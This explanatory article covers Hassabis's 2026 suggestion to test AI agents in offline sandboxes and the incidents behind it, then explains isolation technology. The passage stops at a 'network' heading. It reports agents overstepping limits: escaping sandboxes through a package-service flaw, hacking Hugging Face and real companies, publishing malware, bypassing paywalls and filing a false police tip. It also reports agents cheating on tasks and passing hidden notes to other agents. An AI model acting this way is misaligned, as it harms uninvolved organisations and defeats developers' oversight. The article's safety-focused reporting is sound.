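# Hassabis's October 2026 call for secure testing environments for AI agents

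## What did Hassabis propose in Dublin?

On 14 October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told a conference in Dublin that new AI models should probably first be tested in environments with no outside connection. In the months before, AI systems had broken into company networks and escaped from their developers' closed test environments, incidents Hassabis called "early warning shots". The source for the proposal is CR Hoy's *La IA podría causar “incidentes graves” en uno o dos años* (2026), a Spanish-language AFP news agency dispatch on a Costa Rican site, which paraphrases the idea in one sentence. English-language accounts quote Hassabis at more length on the risks and on regulation, but do not mention the isolated environments.

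### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. If someone asks for a train to Cork, a chatbot lists the departures, while an agent opens the railway's website, picks a seat and pays. The difference matters for safety because a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until a person acts on it, whereas an agent's wrong payment has already gone through by the time anyone looks.

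A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program or agent inside it can reach and change. Web browsers, for example, run a page's code in a sandbox, where it can draw on the screen but cannot open the photos on the laptop unless the owner shares them. A browser's sandbox is still connected to the internet, whereas an offline sandbox has no connection to the internet or to any outside system. Like a learner crashing in a driving simulator, an agent in an offline sandbox can make mistakes without affecting anything outside. Engineers call an offline sandbox air-gapped when the separation is physical, with no cable or radio link that could be switched back on.

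Alignment means making an agent's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. If a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and it deletes every unread message, the inbox is tidy, but the agent hasn't done what the user meant. Containment means limiting what an agent can affect, whatever it tries to do. Giving a child a prepaid card with 20 euros on it similarly limits how much the child can spend without teaching thrift. An offline sandbox contains an agent without changing its aims, though developers can use it to find out what those aims look like in practice.

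Pre-release testing examines a model's abilities and conduct before customers or the public can use it. The testing itself can be dangerous if a model gets out of the test environment, as happened in the recent incidents. According to CR Hoy, models from the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. An offline sandbox addresses this danger.

### The speaker and the occasion

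Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010, when few people in industry took human-level AI seriously, and later sold it to Google for 650 million dollars, according to Huxiu's Chinese retrospective *DeepMind往事* (2026). After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined laboratory. He gave up that post in August 2026. His successor is Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

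Hassabis remained chair, and he is also chief scientist at Alphabet, Google's parent company. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account that credits the news agency Reuters, says he had held the Alphabet post for a few months. Huxiu reports that he was turning his full attention to Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to develop drugs. Some headlines in October still called him the chief of Google DeepMind, which overstates his position. He spoke as a founder and senior scientist, but he no longer ran the laboratory day to day, and none of the accounts presents his remark about testing as a decision on how Google will test its own models.

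Hassabis spoke to an audience that had come mainly to hear about business. *International AI Summit*, from the Irish presidency of the Council of the European Union, describes an event at the Royal Dublin Society's grounds, organised by Ireland's enterprise department, with the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The programme's three strands were the use of AI in particular industries, computing infrastructure, and the opportunities ahead. Attendance was by invitation. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* listed speakers in advance, including executives from Qualcomm, Intel, SAP and Ryanair, and OpenAI's chief financial officer.

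Carolan (2026), in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*, reports that industry executives dominated the agenda and that protesters outside objected to the lack of independent or critical voices. After Irish lawmakers challenged the responsible minister about this, the organisers added one trade union representative in the weeks before the event. The government used the day to launch a "Dublin Declaration" on trusted, safe and sovereign AI in Europe. A speech at such a conference does not bind any company. Hassabis spoke at this October event, not at the 13 November meeting in Dublin where heads of government from across the EU discussed AI, which is covered in Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

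### The remarks

Hassabis's phrase about warning shots was the most widely repeated. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) quotes him as calling the incidents "early warning shots for us" and adding that "systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". The phrase also appears in the summary line of The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). In AFP's Spanish version, which is a little softer, he calls the cases warning signs "in a way".

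The "so" in that quotation shows that Hassabis attributed the modest damage to the limited power of today's systems. He did not credit good defences or good behaviour by the agents. If he is right, the record so far is a poor guide to future damage, because developers are working hardest to make the systems more powerful. Someone who thinks the damage stayed small because people noticed and stepped in would find the same events less worrying.

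He then said that the incidents could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" if the people responsible did not do more. CR Hoy gives this as serious incidents within one to two years, with the same condition. InternetUA reports him saying that the situation could quickly turn critical, but that word is stronger than any in the English quotation, so "major" is safer. InternetUA also cites a report by the news site Axios that people in the industry expected a grave incident sooner, within six to twelve months.

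Under this condition, the industry as a whole, individual companies, and governments all need to do more work on "securing these systems." In the published quotations, Hassabis did not divide the work among them. "Securing" can mean keeping intruders out of an AI system or keeping the system from breaking into other people's computers. Most of the incidents under discussion were of the second kind. Hassabis added that the field could borrow safety practices from biology and the nuclear sector.

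No published account gives Hassabis's remark about sandboxes in his own words. CR Hoy reported, in translation, that he said new AI models should probably first be tested in "sandboxes", isolated environments without a connection, after other companies' models had escaped from the closed environments meant for evaluating them.

The word "probably" makes the sentence a suggestion, much weaker than a demand that governments make such tests compulsory. The hedge may be Hassabis's own or the agency's, and nobody can tell which without the original words. "First" implies that isolation would be followed by a more realistic trial or by release. The sentence also refers to new models, whereas the warnings were about agents. The difference is small, because a model becomes an agent once a developer gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, and without tools it has little means of escape.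 The proposal can therefore reasonably be read as being about agents, though this is an interpretation.

Hassabis proposed offline sandboxes because models had escaped from environments that were already supposed to be closed. A call for sandboxes in general would have asked for something the companies thought they had. An offline environment has no permitted route to the outside for an agent to widen or misuse. AFP's gloss treats "sandbox" and "isolated environment without a connection" as the same thing, but many sandboxes are online. The failures cited were those of "other companies", and Hassabis was speaking as the chair of a competitor. That doesn't make his suggestion wrong, but it did make it easier for him to make.

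Hassabis thought an international regulatory body would eventually be necessary, but that it would have to act quickly to avoid stifling innovation. He described a certification process, built up "dynamically", that would be "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and change with the technology. Under such a scheme, a model that sorts email would presumably face a lighter examination than one able to run code on a power company's network. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) also reports that he wanted a balance between regulation and opportunity. InternetUA notes that he supported the idea of an international standards body but had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar restrictions.

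Hassabis may well want an offline sandbox test to be the first step towards a certificate, but none of these three reports links the two ideas. AFP's dispatch describes the sandboxes without mentioning certification, which appears in The News International and InternetUA. Neither of those mentions sandboxes. A test produces evidence about a model, but certification also requires somebody to decide that the evidence is good enough. A company could run every new model through an offline sandbox for its own information and release it whatever the result.

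Two other remarks attributed to Hassabis are unconfirmed: the words "not healthy yet", and a statement that AI systems must be both aligned and contained. Neither is in CR Hoy, The News International or InternetUA. The Irish presidency of the Council of the European Union streamed the summit live, so a recording could show whether he made them. Until someone finds them in a recording, neither is good evidence of what he thinks.

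### What the proposal leaves open

The one-sentence paraphrase of Hassabis's proposal leaves most of the practical questions unanswered, starting with who would build the testing environments. If each company builds its own, it keeps its unreleased models on its own machines, but it also judges its own work and relies on the same engineering teams whose closed environments had just failed. If a government or an outside body builds them, the companies must hand over their unreleased models, which are some of their most valuable property, or at least give outsiders access to them.

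The accounts also leave unclear which agents would have to be tested in isolation. "New models" could mean only the most capable ones, usually called frontier models, or every release from every developer, including minor updates. It could also exclude models that a developer's own staff use on the company's systems before any customer sees them, which is an important case here. If "first" means before release, staff might use a model this way before the isolated test, whereas "before anything else" would require testing as soon as the model can act.

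Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. An agent that stays in an offline sandbox for a week may have no tendency to leave, or it may have tried and failed. A developer should view those results differently, but a pass mark based only on escape would treat them the same. Hassabis's remarks about proportion suggest that the standard should rise with the risk, but he gave no scale for the risk and didn't say who should set the standard.

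The proposal also leaves open who would pay. Offline copies of websites, company networks and software tools cost money to build and update, and a developer earns nothing from a model held in isolation while competitors sell theirs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a more detailed proposal he made in the summer, for a testing body to which leading developers would at first submit models voluntarily. In the accounts from Dublin, he does not say that this body would run the sandboxes or pay for them.

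### Virkkunen and Smith

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, was one of two other speakers at the summit who addressed the same worry. Before the event, she told reporters that AI companies were competing so intensely that none of them seemed to be putting enough time and resources into testing. She said the companies must be able to control their systems, and that the EU had written to all the major ones to ask what safety and security measures they had in place. The Commission had gained new regulatory powers under the EU's AI Act in August. According to The Irish Times, she also said that hacking incidents and so-called rogue AI undermine trust in the technology. Her speech on stage was more optimistic. Carolan reports that it focused on Europe as an "AI continent" and on public investment in computing, and ended with a poem by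 Seamus Heaney.

Virkkunen spoke on arrival, so her comment was hardly a reply to Hassabis, but it bears on his proposal. She complained about how little testing companies do, while he suggested where they should do it. These concerns can conflict. If a company responded to Virkkunen by doubling the hours its agents spend in an insecure test environment, it would also double the hours in which one might get out. And if, as she says, competition already keeps companies from testing enough, they will likely skip a slower first stage in isolation unless their rivals have to do it too.

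Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the morning's keynote and went further than Hassabis on the law. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he called 2026 a "sobering year" because of rogue AI behaviour and said no company or technology should be above the law. He wanted sensible, balanced regulation that took innovation into account, and he told his own industry to get over its aversion to being regulated. Before the summit, he had told journalists that AI needed "real and effective safety standards" like those in other industries.

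Microsoft's first recommendation was for built-in "safety brakes", controls that let people shut off an AI system or at least slow it down, much like the emergency stop button on an escalator, especially where the system runs critical infrastructure. A brake protects people once a system is in use, but only if someone notices the trouble in time, which is harder when an agent works faster than anyone can read its logs. An offline sandbox doesn't depend on such quick reactions, but its protection ends when the agent leaves it.

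## Which incidents led to the call?

Hassabis names no incident in the published quotations from Dublin, but four sets of incidents involving AI agents had become public in the three months before he spoke. OpenAI disclosed the first on 21 July 2026, Anthropic the second on 30 July, Google the third on 18 September, and Anthropic the fourth on 9 October. In the first three, agents attacked real organisations during hacking exercises set by their developers. The fourth set arose during everyday work on the web.

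### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could attack computer systems, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that check whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with more safeguards. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure the most the two could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks.

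The agents ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, a commercial product that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory fetched the packages from outside that network. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", which was accurate except for the connection through Artifactory.

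On 8 July agents got out by using a flaw in the package service that its maker did not know about. They then looked for the answers to their test, reasoning that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might have them. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents found Hugging Face users' login details on public pages and combined these with weaknesses in the platform's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

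Many agents took part, each with its own task. OpenAI had given them no way to talk to each other, but they left notes in the package service, where later agents found them. In an early note from May, an agent asked any other agent that came across a certain missing file to upload it. By July the agents were using the notes to pass on passwords and working methods, so an agent starting a new task could begin where another had finished.

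OpenAI says the agents were cheating, and that hopeless tasks encouraged them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer OpenAI let them work. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent, and its review found that the training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and got credit. An agent with that history will probably keep looking for a way out of any sandbox when it cannot solve its task, whether or not one exists.

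OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May agents used the package service to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed an agent with access it should not have had. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and to the agents' notes, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, rebuilt the service with tighter settings and reported the flaw to its maker. It kept the connection and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

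Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, quotes Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July, which described an incident unlike any the company had handled before. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research network started an investigation, which connected that attack to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI, which had taken 11 days to notice that its agents were on the internet, disclosed its part on 21 July.

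The agents used one account at each of four other online services, with login details they had also found in public. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. The incident exposed some of Hugging Face's internal data, and the company had to investigate and replace stolen passwords and keys.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package service from that part of its network and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the prototype. It now runs high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls. Agents in these tests may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service that certain tasks need. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of what agents write while they reason. When it raises an alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

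The company says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the June alert also reached the right people, and they let the test continue. The 30-minute rule therefore seems a more important fix than the extra alerts.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its Claude models breaking into real organisations. All three happened in environments built by Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests the hacking abilities of AI models.

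The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard format in security training in which the agent receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden text, the flag. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked. Claude therefore didn't have to find an unknown flaw to get out, as OpenAI's agents did.

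In the first case, Irregular's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one instead. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning identified the company as real at some point in all four runs, but the model never stopped for that reason.

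In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried several ways to get money for a phone number before finding an email provider that did not require one. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model collected that company's login details and used them to get further into its systems.

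In the third case, a research prototype scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these events happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. It informed Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions, which might have stayed unknown for much longer without OpenAI's embarrassment.

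In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its September assessment, Anthropic says it then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

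That assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July it had thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since it had told the models that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless in pursuing the task, and that their reasoning had been biased towards believing in the simulation despite plenty of evidence against it. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The prototype's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation would not have corrected the models' reasoning.

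Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's changes. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and moved its riskiest tests into stronger sandboxes. It also built a monitor that blocks an agent that probes the edge of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Outside testers must now commit to working offline by default and to checking this before every test. They should also make sure each task can be solved.

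Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. The statement that there is no access would then be false, which would give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as fake.

Anthropic also refers to a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. During one of its tests, the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that the institute had to work with GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to remove what the model had left there and notify users the model had dealt with.

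### Google's Gemini

Google's cases happened in May 2026, also during a capture-the-flag exercise at Irregular. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the name of a fictional company again matched a real internet domain, and that some of the test environments were online by mistake. Gemini got into the protected systems of three companies. In one run it tried passwords until one worked, and in two others it found working login details in public code repositories.

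Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had mistaken the websites for part of the test and that it stopped in all three instances. It stopped only after it had broken in and determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Google says that there was no damage. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. If these accounts are right, this was the least harmful of the three sets of break-ins.

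Google does not consider the incidents a case of misalignment. Anthropic took much the same view of its own incidents on 30 July but abandoned it by the end of August, after examining the models' reasoning more closely. Gemini stopped, unlike Opus 4.7, so Google may be right. But Anthropic's prototype also stopped, and the reruns suggested that it stopped partly by luck. Google's conclusion would be more convincing if it were based on similar published experiments.

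Kitson (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, reports that Irregular told all the relevant laboratories about the flaws in late July. Google confirmed its cases only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal had the story, about four months after the events and seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse. Google says it told the three companies and worked with Irregular on its testing procedures. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems and added safeguards.

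AFP's dispatch from Dublin mentions escapes by other companies' models. Less than four weeks earlier, Google had disclosed its own cases, which dated from when Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind. *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”* (刘, 2026) likewise sets his warning beside the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and mentions the European Commission's requests for information from those two companies, but leaves out Google's cases. The omission may be Hassabis's or the reporters'. Excluding Gemini on the grounds that it used an open connection and so never escaped would also exclude Anthropic's models. Hassabis's suggestion is more persuasive if he was speaking from his own laboratory's experience, but unfortunately no account has him saying so.

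One testing firm, Irregular, made the mistakes that led to break-ins by the models of four developers. OpenAI disclosed in August that its models, too, had broken into a real website from one of Irregular's environments, again because of a shared name. Kitson reports that the same flaws lay behind an incident with models from Meta. One set of repairs covers all these cases, but a single contractor's error can also affect much of the industry at once.

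Accounts of the error differ. Irregular says the test environments had internet access unintentionally, while a source told Axios that they had it to make the tests realistic. If the source is right, the access was deliberate, and the error was failing to make sure that everyone knew about it.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared five days before the Dublin summit. It describes four kinds of conduct on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, accessed data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic informed each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic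 considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact.

The best-known case is a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates it to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website contained no description.

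The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay unacceptable. The spam filter kept the harm small, but a plausible false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or point them at an innocent person.

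The agent in this case did something that any visitor to the page could do, without guessing a password or exploiting a flaw. It crossed a limit that Anthropic had in mind but had not written down. The payment cases are less innocent, because a payment page is a clear enough sign that the owner wants money first. *Anthropic's Claude Bypasses Payment Gate to Access Georgia Vote Counts* (Flores, 2026) describes a case in which Claude got election data without going through the site's payment step, and *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) mentions the reuse of access tokens.

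Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains this as working around a restriction instead of stopping when the task cannot be finished as given. OpenAI found the same behaviour in its prototype. But the agents in Anthropic's cases were searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms and collecting information, so the behaviour isn't confined to models that a developer has told to attack something. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have avoided some of the failures, but notes that people give agents vague tasks every day.

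In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". When Hassabis made his suggestion, a competitor had therefore already adopted something close to it, at least temporarily. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that some of the conduct occurred while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work, which the announced suspension does not cover.

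### Would an offline sandbox have prevented them?

A sandbox that was truly offline would have kept all the break-ins from reaching outside organisations, but it would have done less about the conduct described in Anthropic's October report.

| Incident | Setting | What failed | Would an offline sandbox have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Testing | An unknown flaw in a permitted connection | Yes, if the package service had also been offline |
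| Anthropic's four break-ins | Testing | An open connection that Anthropic believed closed | Yes |
| Google's three break-ins | Testing | An open connection, then guessed or exposed passwords | Yes |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Testing | An instruction that did not mention forms | Yes, but the test would have needed copies of web pages |
| Anthropic's other October cases | Testing and internal use | Agents worked around restrictions | In testing, yes; in internal use, no |

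OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents, and in the ordinary sense it had, since they could not open a web page. But they could reach a package service that had internet access. A sandbox is offline only if everything the agent can reach is offline too, so the package service would have needed its own stock of software and no internet connection. Two agents also gained full control of the machine that hosted their sandbox, so a barrier made only of software on that machine might not have contained them either.

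Preventing the cases at Irregular would have required no new technology. Anthropic had already told its models that they were offline, and a check before the test would have shown that they were not. A rule requiring offline tests would have made no difference unless someone had checked the connection.

Isolation is mostly unsuitable for internal use. An agent in an offline sandbox can't, for example, collect figures from public websites for an employee. Testing a model in isolation first might still reveal a tendency to get around restrictions, which the developer could then correct before staff used the model. Anthropic's earlier pre-release tests give some reason for doubt, because they had not led it to expect misconduct as serious as that in the break-ins.

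These incidents came from testing or internal use, not from customers using released products. The tests caused harm partly because of how they work. To measure what a model can do, the developer removes the safeguards that customers' versions have, tells the model to attack something, gives it a great deal of time and repeats the test thousands of times. If the test environment has a security gap, an agent will probably find it while trying to break into things.

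The organisations that were harmed had not agreed to take part, and most did not know a test was under way. Running fewer tests would have spared them, but developers would then have released models without knowing how well they could attack a network. Isolation lets the test go ahead while the developer bears the risk. To do that, it has to begin before the first dangerous test, which may be long before release. OpenAI was never going to release its prototype, so a rule that covered only models intended for release would have missed the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

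## How is an AI agent isolated for testing?

To isolate an agent, a tester gives it a computer to work on and controls everything that computer can reach. Most of the parts are ordinary software engineering tools, and some of the organisations that test agents publish theirs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models. METR has published an online manual for Hawk, its system for running Inspect tests on many machines at once.

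Suppose a hotel's booking system sometimes sells the same room twice when two guests pay at the same moment. An agent has to find and fix the fault, then show that a guest can book a room, pay once and receive a confirmation email. On a live system, a bad fix could charge hundreds of cards by mistake or send guests false notices that they have no rooms. The tester therefore builds a copy of the system that cannot charge real cards or contact real guests.

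### The model and the program that runs its commands

A model only produces output, usually text. To read the hotel's payment code, it writes a command, and an ordinary program, which METR calls the runner, carries it out and sends back the result. The model uses the result to write the next command. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished or the run reaches a limit.

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, while its commands execute inside it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, describes this separation as a distinguishing feature of Inspect, which also runs outside the sandbox and sends the commands in. The sandbox can work without a network because Inspect handles all contact with the model.

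The sandbox still has one channel to the outside, through which the runner sends commands and receives results. The runner may well be online, as Hawk's is. UK AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day use this channel to attack Inspect. "Offline" here means that nothing inside the sandbox can open a connection to the outside.

An air-gapped test is harder to arrange because the model has to run inside the isolated environment too. A developer can do that with its own model, but an outside tester who reaches the model over the internet would need a copy from the developer. If Hassabis meant a physical air gap, only the developers could run the tests at first, but outside testers could run them now if he meant an offline sandbox like those Inspect provides.

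Some products put the agent's program, which connects to the model, inside the sandbox. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a version for programmers who use coding agents on their own computers. Because the program has to reach the model, the sandbox normally needs a connection to the company that supplies it. Docker sends this traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each connection against a set of rules. This design is sensible for daily work, but the sandbox is not offline.

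The drawback of keeping the runner outside the sandbox is that tools can run outside it too. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, only the work a tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside it. Inspect's web search tool doesn't use the sandbox, and a tester's own tool may reach the internet even when the sandbox has no connection.

Some model providers also run web search or code execution on their own servers, where the tester's network rules have no effect. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises testers to treat such a tool as network access and to leave it off in high-risk tests unless the test is about that tool. Hawk can refuse requests that use these tools. Its error message doesn't name the setting that would allow the request, because the model under test might read it.

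In the hotel test, web search would let the agent look up how a payment library works, which is harmless. It would also let the agent send a guest's name to an outside company in a search query. The tester should switch search off and put the library's manual in the sandbox.

### The machine

The agent's commands run on a computer. The kernel, the core of the computer's operating system, controls memory, files, network connections and everything else that programs share. To open a file, for example, a program sends the kernel a request known as a system call. If the kernel mishandles an unusual call, a hostile program may be able to take control of the kernel and everything that runs on the machine. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel receives the agent's system calls.

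An ordinary container relies on the host's kernel to isolate the agent. The kernel gives the container a private view of files and running programs and limits its memory and processor time. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but one serious kernel flaw can let an agent escape.

A tester can reduce the risk by blocking system calls that the agent doesn't need. This works well for a simple program. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program requires 15 different system calls, but cites a count of 224 for a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The hotel agent will run a web server, a database and whatever tools it chooses for the repair, so a strict list of allowed calls would probably break something.

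gVisor, an open-source program from Google, adds a layer between the container and the host. It plays the part of the kernel, receives the agent's system calls and answers them itself. If a program asks for its own identification number, for instance, gVisor looks the number up in its own table without asking the host. When it does need the host, it makes a call of its own from a short permitted list, and it never passes the agent's call straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code, as gVisor's introduction for security researchers points out.

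The extra layer adds time. In a post about its use at the Chinese company Ant, gVisor (2021) reported that one of the simplest system calls took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux, 830 in the faster of two gVisor modes and 6,249 in the slower. The gVisor figures come from an old processor, and the project has since replaced the slower mode, so they give only a rough idea of the delay.

Most work slows down far less than that. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for plain computation or reading memory, but large slowdowns for programs that mostly make system calls or handle many small files. The hotel's database might therefore run noticeably slower, though the model wouldn't, because it runs elsewhere. gVisor also lacks some of Linux's functions, so a few programs don't work in it.

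A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent can take complete control of that kernel and still be inside the virtual machine. To escape, it has to defeat either the monitor, which is the software that connects the simulated computer to the real one, or the part of the host's kernel that supports the virtual machine. The developers of gVisor, an alternative to virtual machines, call them "the gold standard of workload isolation". They also warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware by itself makes a system more secure, because much depends on what the host exposes to the virtual machine.

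Virtual machines used to start too slowly and use too much memory for every small job to get a new one. Amazon wrote Firecracker, a stripped-down program for running virtual machines, so that its cloud customers could work this way. It has about 50,000 lines of code, against more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a widely used alternative. Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that a Firecracker machine started in under 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. Disk and network access were well below what the hardware could do. Firecracker handled around 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and about 15 gigabits a second over a network connection on which the host reached 44. The engineers expected to improve both. Even the 2020 speeds would probably not noticeably slow a booking system for one hotel.

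Tools such as Kata Containers let testers start a virtual machine with almost the same commands as a container, so they don't have to build on Firecracker themselves. *Kata Containers Isolation*, in the documentation for the popular container management system Kubernetes, explains that each sandbox gets its own kernel instead of sharing the host's.

The last method is to run the test on a separate physical computer. Programs that share a processor can sometimes learn about each other from small differences in timing, even from inside separate virtual machines, and gVisor generally doesn't protect against this. Amazon switched off one processor feature on its Firecracker machines for this reason. A computer that runs only the test avoids the problem. Cloud companies rent out whole machines, but these are still attached to the company's network, so they aren't air-gapped.

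| Method | What it shares with its host | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | Very low | Starts quickly and runs at nearly full speed |
| Container with gVisor | The hardware, and the kernel through a short list of calls | A little memory, and some software will not run | Full speed for computation, slower for system calls and files |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, through a monitor and the host's kernel | From about 3 to 131 megabytes of extra memory each in the 2020 tests | Starts in anything from an eighth of a second to several seconds, with slower disks and networks |
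| Separate computer | Nothing, except any network that connects them | A whole computer for each run | Full speed, but slow to wipe and prepare for the next run |

Developers repeat each test many times, so giving each run its own computer quickly becomes expensive. One large server can hold thousands of Firecracker machines, each with its own copy of the hotel. With separate computers, developers would need thousands of them to run as many tests at once.

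Hawk's stricter setting uses a virtual machine if the operator has set one up, and gVisor otherwise. Its standard setting usually uses an ordinary container. None of Hawk's stronger methods can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, so a test that needs one has to use an ordinary container for that part. To compensate, METR suggests either blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or using dedicated machines. An agent whose task is to train another AI model would therefore get the weakest barrier unless the tester paid for dedicated machines. The hotel's system doesn't need a graphics processor, so a small virtual machine suits it well.

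### The network

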